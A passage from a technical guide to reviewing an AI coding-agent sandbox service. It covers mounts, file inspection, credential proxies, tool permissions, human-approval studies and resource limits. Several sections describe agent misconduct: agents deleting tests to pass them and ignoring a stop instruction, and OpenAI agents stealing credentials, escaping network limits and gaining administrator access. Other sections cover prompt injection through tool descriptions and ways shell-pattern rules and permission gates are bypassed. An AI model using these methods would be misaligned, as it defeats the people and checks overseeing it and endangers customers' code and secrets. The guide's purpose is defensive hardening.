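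| /results | Private and writable | Test reports | Log viewer, support staff | The host accepts only plain text of limited size |

NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, which documents its NemoClaw sandbox, explains the first row. An agent that can write to /usr could replace common programs with malicious versions, and one that can write to /etc could change how the sandbox looks up internet addresses. In a microVM that serves a single job, such changes would mostly damage that job. They would be more serious if the company uses programs inside the microVM to collect logs or prepare the pull request.

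The column for later readers is probably the hardest to complete, because the people who set up a mount often don't know who uses the files afterwards. In the last row, for example, a support worker might open a test report in a web browser, which would run any script the agent had put in it. Host directories that aren't in the table, such as home folders and other customers' workspaces, should not be available in the sandbox.

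### Inspecting files on the way out

Docker advises users to treat files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The example company's agent produces an actual pull request, but before anyone reviews it, the pull-request tool handles the files and the customer's CI service may run them.

The company should first stop the run's processes or take a snapshot of the workspace, so that the files can't change during the inspection. A program outside the sandbox can then compare the workspace with the revision the company saved at the start of the job. The program should not run Git in the agent's copy, because the agent may have changed that copy's settings and hooks. The comparison separates what the agent wrote from what the customer already had.

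Next, the program should reject sockets, devices, links that lead outside the project, and files marked to run with their owner's privileges. It should also limit the size and number of files. Like the package mirror, it reads material that an attacker may have prepared, so it needs its own sandbox with no secrets in it.

The company can then apply the accepted changes to a fresh clone that has never been inside an agent's sandbox, and open the pull request from there. This leaves out the agent's .git directory and any hooks in it. Like lockfile changes, changes to CI instructions, build scripts, editor tasks and agent settings should have a person's approval before the company uploads them, because the customer's CI service may run the new commands as soon as they arrive. Even an unchanged build script will usually run the agent's new tests, so customers should also keep secrets out of the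 CI jobs that handle these pull requests.

This procedure can ensure that a developer has the chance to read the agent's code before the company or the customer runs it with access to anything valuable. It will not find a backdoor in ordinary source code, which can look just like the feature the customer asked for. To test the procedure, the reviewer can run a job on a repository they own and have it add a Git hook, an editor task, a CI instruction and a link to a file outside the project, all harmless and each with its own marker. The hook and the link should never leave the sandbox, and the task and the CI instruction should reach the pull request only after someone has approved them.

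## Which credentials can the agent use?

Inspecting the files that leave the sandbox protects customers only if the agent has no other way to upload them. In the example system, every run has a Git token, so an agent that follows an injected instruction could bypass the pull-request tool and push unapproved CI instructions straight to the customer's repository. The reviewer needs to know which tokens, passwords, private keys and other credentials the agent can use, what each one permits and whether the job requires it.

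### Where credentials enter the environment

Many credentials get into a sandbox without anyone deciding to put them there. A program normally inherits its environment variables, which are named settings, from the program that started it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for open-source projects, warns that every command an agent runs can therefore inherit cloud keys from a developer's shell start-up file. Magpie starts the agent through a wrapper that removes those keys. Servers can leak their variables too. According to OpenAI, its agents' datasets extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers in July, including production credentials from environment variables.

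| Place | How a credential gets there | Check that does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The operator sets them, or the agent program inherits them | List the names without the values |
| Files | A mount or repository includes cloud settings, .env files or private keys | List the paths and the type of secret in each |
| Command history and process lists | Someone types a secret as part of a command | Search for a planted fake secret |
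| Image layers | One build step adds a secret and a later step deletes it | Scan every layer, not just the final files |
| Logs and transcripts | A program prints its settings, or a user pastes a token into the conversation | Search for a planted fake secret |
| Cloud metadata service | The host has its own cloud identity | Try to connect, without requesting credentials |
| Forwarded SSH agent | The operator shares its socket with the sandbox | List the public keys it offers |
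| Tool servers | Each server has its own login to another service | Ask for each server's account and permissions |

Reviewers can easily overlook credentials in conversations. NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* has the user paste a GitHub token into the chat, which makes the token part of the model's input and probably of any saved transcript.

An agent that uses a tool server may never see the credential, but it can ask the server to use it. Docker warns that local tool servers run on the host with the host's permissions, even when the agent is in a microVM. Apache Magpie adds that tool servers that a developer has installed for all projects bring their tokens into every session.

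The customer's repository may also contain secrets, which the example company can neither limit nor revoke. The company should scan each repository before a run starts, leave out files such as .env if the tests work without them, and tell the customer what it found. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files to remove before sharing a directory, even a read-only one, including files that hold saved Git passwords and package registry tokens.

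### Finding secrets without copying them

A review that copies working credentials into its report creates another leak. The reviewer can run a search tool inside the environment and have it output only the location and type of each match. The report should give each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and the identifier the issuing service uses for it. It should also leave out partial values. Docker's command for listing stored secrets, for example, hides the middle of each value but shows both ends, according to *Manage credentials*.

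Search patterns for credentials go out of date. In April 2026, GitHub began introducing a new format for one kind of token, so a tool that looks for exactly 40 characters could miss tokens in the new format.

To check whether secrets leak into logs, command history or transcripts, the reviewer can replace a real secret with a fake one that has a unique value, run a typical job and search those records for the value. If it appears, a real secret would have leaked too. A reviewer who finds a real secret in a log should ask the company to replace it, even if nobody appears to have used it.

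### Four ways to give a run access

| Arrangement | Can the agent read it? | Can it use it? | Can it use it elsewhere? | Can it use it after the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived secret in the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the secret expires or someone revokes it |
| Short-lived, limited token in the sandbox | Yes | Yes, within the token's permissions | Yes, until it expires | Only for the rest of its lifetime |
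| Credential proxy | No, unless a service returns it | Yes, within the proxy's rules | No, if the proxy accepts only that run's requests | No, if the proxy cuts off the run when it ends |
| No credential | No | No | No | No |

An agent that copies a secret can use it outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's limits don't apply. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face's VPN credentials to connect a machine at another company to Hugging Face's private network, which got them around its network restrictions.

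Putting a token in the sandbox is still common because it is simple. The documentation for E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, includes examples that pass a Git username and token directly to commands in the sandbox. The token alone determines whether this belongs in the first or second row of the table.

A forwarded SSH agent resembles a credential proxy, since the private keys stay on the host, but it usually has no rules about what it signs. Code in the sandbox could log in to any server that accepts the developer's keys and that the network rules allow. It could also sign commits in the developer's name, and those signatures remain valid after the run. An operator who needs SSH can start a separate SSH agent that holds one key for one repository. The example company has no reason to forward any SSH agent.

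### A request through a credential proxy

Suppose that run A needs to fetch a branch of the customer's repository that the company did not copy at the start. With a proxy, the request could go like this:

1. Git sends the request to the proxy with a run credential, which identifies run A and works only at the proxy.
2. The proxy checks that the request came from run A's sandbox and that the run is still active.
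3. The proxy decrypts the request and compares its destination, method, path and content with the rules for run A.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes any login details the agent supplied and adds the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again, verifies the Git service's certificate and sends it.
6. The Git service checks the token's permissions and replies. The proxy passes the reply to run A and logs the request and its result, but not the token.

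Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar Git proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions. ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, shows in its documentation how to confirm that a proxy works. The sandbox's log shows a request without a token, the proxy's log shows that the proxy added a header, and the receiving service's log shows a token cut off after one letter. The reviewer can ask for the same three log entries from the example system.

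The third step requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, because otherwise the proxy can't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic also notes that some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly. A firewall should block those connections, so that the programs fail instead of bypassing the rules. Alternatively, the operator can avoid decrypting the agent's traffic by providing a tool outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated request.

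Removing any login details the agent supplies, in the fourth step, prevents it from leaking code through an attacker's account. An attacker could include a token for their own account in an injected instruction, and the agent could then use it to upload the customer's code to the attacker's repository on the same approved service. Docker's proxy overwrites the login header for services it manages.

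A reviewer should also check whether the agent can get the secret back from a host that receives it. Docker has an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request to an approved host, including the body. If that host displays or stores what it receives, the agent may be able to read the secret there. OpenAI's report lists capturing reflected tokens among its agents' methods. The reviewer can test for this safely with a fake secret and a test service that repeats its input.

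Anthropic lists keeping credentials in one place as a benefit of using a proxy. This makes them easier to guard, but it also adds another shared service that could expose all forty customers if an agent took it over. The example company can limit the damage by running a separate proxy process for each run, outside the microVM, and giving each process only that run's token.

### Misusing access without copying it

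An agent that cannot copy a token can still make any request the proxy's rules permit. If the rules allow every request to the Git service, the agent can delete branches or publish private code. Narrower rules permit fewer of these actions.

| Limit | Rule in the example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Only the Git service | Use any repository or feature that the token covers |
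| Method | Only the request types the job needs | Push as well as fetch, because Git uses the POST method for both |
| Path | Only the customer's repository | Push to any branch that the token can change |
| Content | Only new commits on the run's own branch | Put a backdoor or a copied secret in those commits |

NVIDIA's tutorial shows how easily a policy meant for one repository can leave gaps. Its proxy initially blocks writes to GitHub and logs the method, path and reason for each refusal. The tutorial then adds a policy that allows fetching and pushing for a single repository, with a separate path for each operation. But the policy also allows all GraphQL read queries, and path rules can't limit these to one repository because GitHub's GraphQL interface uses the same path for all of them. Another rule, meant for package downloads, lets Python programs connect to GitHub, apparently without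 any path limits.

The sandbox in the tutorial also holds the user's token, which gives access to far more than one repository. An agent could probably read the user's other private repositories, although NVIDIA describes access to unlisted repositories as blocked. A token limited to one repository would have closed both gaps, which is a good reason to limit the token as well as the proxy.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* states that the GitHub proxy allows pushes only to the session's current branch and API requests only to repositories attached to the session. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account. The two statements may refer to different operations, such as API requests and cloning. A reviewer can check by creating a test repository that the account can see but the session does not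 need, then trying each operation on it.

Apache Magpie runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox, so the tool can use a token that the agent cannot read. The sandbox's network rules then do not apply to the tool, and Magpie relies mainly on a person confirming each change.

Content rules have the least certain effect, because a proxy cannot reliably recognise a backdoor or a disguised secret. The data's destination may matter more. If the agent copies part of a private file into a branch of the same repository, the people who can read the branch could probably already read the file, but if it copies the text into a public repository, anyone can read it.

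### A 90-day token and a one-hour token

Suppose a customer has 200 repositories and a thief steals the Git token from run A. Both tokens below can read and write code.

| Action | Token for all 200 repositories, valid for 90 days | Token for one repository, valid for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the code that run A is working on | Yes | Yes, if the thief acts within the hour |
| Copy the other 199 repositories | Yes | No |
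| Read code that developers add next week | Yes, unless the token has expired | No |
| Push a malicious commit | To any repository, unless branch rules prevent it | To one repository, with the same exception |
| Leave that commit in place after the token expires | Yes | Yes |

A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life can use the first one for an average of 45 days and the second for an average of 30 minutes. But copying one repository may take less than a minute, so the one-hour limit does little to protect the code run A is using. It mainly stops the thief from coming back later. Restricting the token to one repository protects the other 199.

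GitHub issues one-hour tokens to apps that a customer has installed. The app can request a token for particular repositories and permissions, but if it doesn't specify any, the token covers everything the customer granted, which may be the whole organisation. GitHub's response lists the token's expiry time, its permissions and any repositories it is limited to. The control plane can save these details without saving the token, so the reviewer can compare them with what the job needs.

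The example company can keep both kinds of token out of the sandbox. Its control plane can use a read-only token to copy the repository before the agent starts, and its pull-request tool can use a separate token to upload the changes after inspection. Jobs that need more code while running can fetch it through the proxy with read-only access. The app's private key, which the control plane uses to request tokens, needs the most protection because anyone who steals it can request tokens for every customer.

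### Why each run needs its own identity

The Artifactory credential that OpenAI's runs shared let agents leave notes for one another. In late June, agents also combined it with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and became administrators. They then created their own administrator accounts, which did not depend on the original credential.

When several runs share a credential, a service can't use it to apply different rules to each run. Responders can't revoke it for one run without cutting off the others, and they can't tell from the credential in a log which run made the request. They may be able to identify the run from network addresses or other records, but only if someone kept them. OpenAI's report lists insufficient attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address.

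Giving each run its own credential would not have prevented the whole incident. With the same write access, the agents could still have left notes, and the renewal flaw might have worked just as well. Read-only access would have stopped the original notes. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents wrote messages without any credential, and on 9 July Artifactory issued one-year tokens to anonymous callers. A reviewer should therefore test every service both with a valid credential and without one.

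A platform gives a running program a workload identity so that the program does not need a shared password. In the example, the control plane could sign a short-lived statement containing the run's number, its customer and an expiry time. Software on the host would add the statement to requests from that run's microVM, so the agent could use the identity but not copy it. The mirror would check the statement before allowing a download. The host's own cloud identity could not replace this one, because all forty runs would share it.

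Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes such an arrangement for Kubernetes, with tokens that last 60 seconds and a proxy that forwards each request under the identity of the agent that made it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets operators give a sandbox access without putting a key inside it, and the sandbox cannot pass that access to another sandbox. The reviewer can check for the same property in the example by trying to use run A's proxy credential from run B.

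### Rotation, revocation and attribution

Rotating a credential means replacing it on a schedule, and revoking it means making the service refuse it immediately. Operators sometimes replace the stored copy of a secret and assume they have done both. In Anthropic's cloud environments, each session copies its environment variables when it starts, so running sessions keep the old values. According to a newer version of the documentation, Anthropic also lets users store network secrets that sessions can use but not read.

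A proxy can also keep using a credential after it has been replaced. When Docker's proxy gets a service credential from a password manager or another program, it caches the credential for 55 minutes by default. If it fetched a token at 11:59 and the operator replaced that token at 12:00, the proxy would keep using the old one until 12:54. During that time, either the old token still works or the agent's requests fail. Docker users can shorten the period or turn off the cache.

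In an emergency, the company has to revoke the credential at the service that accepts it. It also has to find anything that someone created or copied with it, such as new accounts, longer-lasting tokens or signing keys. The reviewer can test revocation with a credential for a test repository by asking the operators to revoke it, continuing to make harmless requests both through the proxy and directly, and recording when the last one succeeded.

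Good records can also help two companies discover that they are investigating the same attack. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. That overlap helped OpenAI connect the attack to its agents.

A proxy can make attribution harder because the outside service can identify only the account behind the token. Anthropic, for example, posts some of Claude's replies on GitHub under the user's name, with a label saying that the agent wrote them. In the example system, GitHub may attribute every pull request to the company's app, whichever run produced it. The company should therefore put the run's number in each pull request and record which token the run used. To test these records, the reviewer can pick an old pull request and ask the operators to identify the run,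 the token and the customer's original request.

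## Which tools can the agent call, and what enforces the limits?

Good records let the company trace a pull request after the agent has opened it, but a check is also needed beforehand to determine whether the run may open it. A complete permission specifies the tool, the caller, the arguments, the resource and the time. The rule "The agent may open pull requests" is too loose because it specifies only the tool.

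| Part | Rule for run A |
|---|---|
| Caller | Run A's agent program, which proves its identity with the run credential |
| Tool | The pull-request tool, but not the tool that merges pull requests |
| Arguments | From run A's own branch to the project's main branch |
| Resource | The one repository that the customer chose for this job |
| Time | Once, before the job ends |

If the permission didn't name a specific repository, the agent could open a pull request in any other repository that the token covers, and if it had no time limit, a confused agent could open a hundred of them.

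### Four places to put a limit

The company could tell the agent not to push code straight to a customer's main branch, but according to Anthropic, instructions like this affect what Claude tries to do, not what Claude Code allows. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

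The agent program can also compare each tool call with a list of rules before running it. This works even if an attacker has fooled the model, but it checks only the calls that pass through the program.

The Git service can reject any push to the main branch that comes from the company's app, whichever program sent the push. But it can't check whether the customer asked for the change.

Finally, the operating system can restrict every process in the sandbox, including test scripts. The kernel can block a connection to the Git service but not a particular use of it, because branches and pull requests do not exist at the kernel level.

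### Tracing one pull request

When run A finishes its work, the model returns a call to the pull-request tool with a title, a description and a branch name. In a well-designed system, the call would go like this:

1. The standing instructions told the model to open one pull request after the tests pass. The model may ignore them, so no later step relies on them.
2. The agent program checks that run A may use the tool and that the arguments fit the rule. It refuses a call that names another repository.
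3. The pull-request tool, which runs outside the sandbox, looks up run A's repository in the control plane's records instead of trusting the call. It checks that the run has not already opened a pull request, has the files inspected and adds the token.
4. The Git service checks the token's permissions and the repository's branch rules, then creates the pull request.

These steps still depend on the operating system, because a test script could skip the second and third steps if it could contact the Git service directly with a write token. A reviewer can test each check separately by sending a forbidden request to the agent program, to the pull-request tool and to the Git service, and then trying to contact the Git service from a shell in the sandbox. Each check should block the corresponding attempt on its own.

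### Why a shell can make other rules irrelevant

A shell can start almost any program, so an agent with a shell can often use it to do what another tool's rules forbid. Anthropic points out that limiting Claude's web-fetch tool to certain sites does not limit network access if Claude can also run download programs from the shell. A rule against reading a file covers Claude's file tools and familiar commands such as cat, but not a Python script that opens the file. NVIDIA reports that attackers commonly get around allowlists by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

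Operators often restrict shell commands by matching their text. For example, a Claude Code rule can refuse commands that begin with "git push", but it misses commands that put Git options before "push". A rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub addresses can fail if the address is in a variable or if an approved address redirects elsewhere. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

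A longer list of patterns would catch more variants, but some commands reveal almost nothing about their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the file, including code that a coding agent may have just written.

Rules that allow commands can also be too broad. Some development tools run another command given as an argument, so a rule that allows any use of such a tool allows every command. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. An operator who expects the more specific rule to take precedence may end up loosening the deny rule for everything.

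Matching text still helps prevent accidents, and NVIDIA considers it a possible backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured. The example company can't remove the shell, because the agent has to run tests. The company should therefore assume that the agent can do anything the sandbox permits, and keep more powerful tools, such as the pull-request tool, outside the sandbox.

### Permission checks and sandboxes

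By default, Claude Code asks for approval before running a command that it recognises as deleting the working directory or another critical path. Anthropic's deployment guide calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and advises operators to use file-system controls to limit what the agent can write. The gate works only if Claude Code recognises the command before running it. A sandbox restricts the running process, so its limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. Teaching slides from UT Austin draw the same distinction between what an agent can touch and when it must ask.

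Operators can also overestimate what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file and web tools run outside it and follow the permission rules, so blocking a directory in the sandbox settings does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it. Hooks and local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. To put everything inside one boundary, an operator has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure.

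Even shell commands can run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and a rule that allows the command also approves the retry automatically. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. A reviewer can test whether the sandbox is enforced by asking the agent to create a marker file in a forbidden directory. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

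### AgentBound's test of a malicious tool server

Tool servers outside the agent's sandbox need their own limits. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. MCP does not itself restrict what a server can do on the machine. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each server in a container with a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular directories and addresses, and the container blocks everything else.

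The researchers wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private SSH key and ran it in three conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The server read the key and sent it out |
| Network blocked | The server read the key but could not send it |
| Network and file access restricted | The server could not read the key |

Blocking the network alone is a weaker defence than the result suggests, because a server that has read a key could include it in its reply to the model, and the agent might then send the key out with a different tool.

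AgentBound also stopped six of ten malicious servers from a public set of security challenges and part of a seventh, which combined several attacks. Of the three it did not stop, two put instructions into the model's input without needing any restricted resource, and one exploited a flaw in the server's own logic that did not involve system resources.

Bühler and colleagues wrote the manifests for these ten servers by hand, as they did for the SSH test, and one tester approved the specific permissions. The results therefore show that the container can enforce a good manifest, but not that a busy operator would write one. The team also built a program that generates manifests from a server's source code. Its output matched human-written manifests on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%) about whether a server needed a capability. Many of those decisions were probably easy, such as whether a database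 tool needs a camera, and only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. The 80.9% accuracy given in the paper's summary is based on the judgments of the servers' developers. It appears to rest on 21 verdicts, because about three-quarters of the 96 projects contacted did not respond.

AgentBound's container installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so a malicious install script might run with open network access, possibly with the user's files already mounted. Installing the package in a separate container without access to those files would be safer.

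### Deterministic authorisation before a call

A manifest can allow a payment tool to contact a bank, but it can't distinguish a $50 payment from a $5,000 one. A program that checks the arguments of every call against a fixed policy can. This is called pre-action authorisation, and it is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same decision, which rules out asking a language model. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, defines it as

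authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P is a signed "passport" that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, Π is the policy, D is the decision and L is a signed log entry. The software denies the call if the passport is not active, if it doesn't include the capability, if no policy covers that capability or if any rule forbids the arguments. Otherwise it allows the call, or refers it to a person if the passport requires approval. The published software did not yet include that last option.

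An attacker can't change such a check's decision through persuasive text, but could bypass the check by taking over the agent program, because that program has to call the check before each tool. In the example, the company should repeat the important checks in the pull-request tool, where the agent can't reach them.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest where participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. With a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy denied only five requests, so this rate mostly measures how easily people could fool the model. With a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

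The strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0, so it blocked every transfer, legitimate or fraudulent. The contest therefore shows that the check worked as programmed, but not that a usable banking policy would have stopped the same people. A better test would allow ordinary payments and count both the fraudulent payments allowed and the legitimate ones refused. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

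### What permitted calls can still do

Checking calls one at a time misses harm caused by a combination of calls. Uchibeke acknowledges that an agent could stay under a limit on each transfer but exceed the intended total by making many small transfers. In the example, run A is allowed to read a private settings file and open a pull request, but if the repository is public, doing both could publish the file. A rule against this would have to track what the run has read and where that information went, so it's simpler to keep secrets out of the workspace.

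Permitted calls can also have harmful arguments. In one AgentBound test, a clock tool's description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. AgentBound didn't block this, because the transfer tool was allowed to make transfers. A list of approved recipients would have helped.

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that several participants had seen agents go beyond their instructions while staying inside the permitted workspace. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might delete the test, using only its permission to edit files. The study also notes that agents are designed to try another way after a refusal, so denying one tool does little if another can do the same thing.

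### How reliable is human approval?

Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Those who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who reviewed each action themselves, and 14.5 points less than those who relied on the model.

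The standing rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Based on these totals, the group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, while people who approved every action individually let through about 40%. The participants were not developers and had nothing real at stake, but the result suggests that approval is a poor main defence.

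Developers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues say they can't establish the cause. The finding matters to the example company because its last check is a customer's developer reading a pull request.

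The number of requests could also overwhelm careful reviewers. If each of the forty runs generated five approval requests an hour, one reviewer would have 18 seconds per request.

### Unclear requests and reused approvals

People can't make a good decision about an approval request if it doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it examined, and automatic approval to 80. According to the paper, frequent, uninformative requests lead users to allow everything. A more useful request than "Run this script?" would name the files or data affected, where they will go and whether anyone can undo the action.

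An approval for one action can also authorise later ones that nobody has considered. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. According to Anthropic, when a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, it saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository. If a user approves "npm test" this way and the agent later edits the project's test script, the old approval covers the new code, because the command runs whatever test script the project defines.

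NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers one approval for repeated runs inadequate. For less dangerous actions, *Options, Not Clicks* proposes saved approvals that cover only a particular boundary, such as one directory, instead of every use of a tool.

The example company should attach each approval to a digest of the exact changes the person saw, so the pull-request tool can refuse anything the agent changed afterwards. An approval should also expire when the job ends.

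### Which decisions merit a person?

A request should go to a person if the right answer depends on something the software can't know, such as whether the customer wants a new build script, and if such requests are rare enough to read properly. Asking when the answer is always yes only trains people to approve without reading, and asking when it should always be no creates a chance that someone approves by mistake. NVIDIA's rules for writing files divide requests the same way.

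| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit source files or run tests in the sandbox | Automatic | The sandbox limits the damage |
| Open one pull request with ordinary source changes | Automatic, after inspection | A developer can still reject it |
| Change a lockfile, build script or CI instruction | Customer's developer | The change may be legitimate, but it can run new code elsewhere |
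| Open a second pull request | Customer's developer | The job may need it, but it exceeds the normal rule |
| Merge a pull request or push to the main branch | Prohibited | The agent would be approving its own work |
| Change the agent's saved configuration | Prohibited | It could weaken the limits on later runs |
| Use another customer's repository or run a command outside the sandbox | Prohibited | No job needs it |

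Much of the reduction in approval requests comes from the first row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. The paper adds that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly, so the company should turn on automatic approval only after the sandbox has passed its own tests.

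The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Its jobs run unattended, and a developer may be asleep when a request arrives. The tool should refuse the action after a fixed time, and the agent should report what it could not finish. Allowing the action by default would let an attacker get approval by waiting until night.

Reviewers can test whether the remaining approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to decide and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends inserting harmless but clearly wrong proposals to see whether people notice, and having the system block them before they take effect. In the example, the reviewer could use a test customer's account to request approval for a CI change unrelated to the job. If the usual approvers accept several such requests,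 the company should prohibit that kind of change or find another way to check it.

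## What limits a run, and what remains after it ends?

Even a run that makes only permitted tool calls can harm the other thirty-nine. Its tests can use up the host's memory, and a program it started in the background can keep working after the agent reports that the job is done. The reviewer must therefore check how much of each shared resource a run can use, and whether the company can remove everything the run leaves behind.

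### What enforces each limit?

Linux control groups, or cgroups, arrange processes in a tree and limit what each branch can use. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a limit on a run also applies to every program that its tests launch. Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), the kernel's own description of the feature, describes limits on processor time, memory, the number of processes and the speed of disk access. An older edition of the Linux kernel documentation lists a few more limits, but none on disk space, file count or network traffic, so the company needs other ways to limit those.

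| Resource | What can enforce the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Control group | The run's processes wait for their next share |
| Memory | Control group | The kernel tries to free memory, then kills a process |
| Number of processes | Control group | The run can't start another process |
| Disk input and output | Control group | Reading and writing slow down |
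| Disk space | Virtual disk of fixed size, or a file-system quota | Writing fails |
| Number of files | The same | Creating a file fails, even if there is space left |
| Network traffic | Rate limit and byte counter on the host's side of the connection | Traffic slows down or stops |
| Elapsed time | Timer in the control plane | The control plane ends the run |
| Paid calls | Spending counter in the service that forwards the calls | The service refuses the call |

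Control groups restrict nothing until someone sets a limit. A limit also applies to all the groups below it, so a run can't escape it by creating groups of its own. A run could escape its limits if it had write access to the files that hold them, so the reviewer should test for that access.

The limit on disk access can miss some writes. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. According to Heo, the kernel can attribute these delayed writes to the right group only on certain file systems, including ext4 and XFS. On others, it attributes them to the root group, which has no limit.

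In the example, the agent may control the kernel inside its microVM, so the company should apply control groups on the host to the program that runs each microVM. The host can then limit the microVM's total memory and processor time. The host can't count the processes inside, but a script that starts thousands of them will exhaust only its own microVM's resources.

A run needs both an idle timeout and a maximum total time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek runs its agents' code. Users can set an idle timeout, which ends a sandbox that has stopped doing anything. But a process that does a little pointless work now and then may never count as idle, so the maximum is needed to stop it. The maximum is harder to choose, because a tight limit would end some legitimate jobs. DeepSeek's containers lasted a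 median of 17.4 minutes, but about one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

A spending limit can fail when calls arrive together. Suppose run A has $1 left and sends ten model calls at once, each costing up to $0.50. If the service checks the balance before each call but deducts the cost afterwards, all ten calls pass and the run spends up to $5. The service should reserve each call's maximum cost before forwarding it, and would then accept only two. Any helper agents that run A starts should draw on the same budget. Similarly, an agent on DeepSeek's platform can pass part of its quota to a subproject, but no more than the parent has.

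### Forty runs on a 64 GiB host

Suppose the company gives every run a memory limit of 4 GiB. Together, the forty runs could then request 40 × 4 = 160 GiB from a machine that has 64 GiB. Linux accepts these settings because each limit is only a ceiling and reserves nothing. If the company keeps 8 GiB for the host itself and wants all forty runs to fit at once, each run can have

(64 − 8) / 40 = 1.4 GiB

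That is probably too little for some ordinary jobs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 coding tasks that Claude Code carried out with two different models. Memory use was about 185 MB early in a task, and tests and package installations typically pushed it to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at about 4 GB, 15.4 times the task's average, and fell back within seconds. A limit near the average would kill such a job, and reserving enough for the peak would leave most of the memory unused most of the time.

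The company could make runs queue. If it reserves 4 GiB for each run, 14 runs fit into the available 56 GiB and the other 26 wait for earlier runs to finish. Alternatively, it could overcommit by starting runs whose limits add up to more than the host has, expecting that they won't all need their full share at once. DeepSeek does this on a large scale, with up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one machine.

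In the example, it would be better to keep all forty runs open but queue their tool calls. Suppose a run needs 0.25 GiB while it waits for the model and up to 4 GiB during a heavy call, such as a test suite. Forty waiting runs take 40 × 0.25 = 10 GiB, which leaves 46 GiB. Each heavy call needs up to 3.75 GiB more, so twelve can proceed at the same time.

Jobs that start together tend to install their packages together, and a hostile customer could start thirteen jobs and have them all use 4 GiB at the same moment. The company should therefore enforce the queue and limit how many of one customer's runs share a host. If each run spent 10% of its time on heavy calls, independently of the others, more than twelve runs would make them at once only about 0.009% of the time. That estimate doesn't apply when jobs start together or a customer coordinates them.

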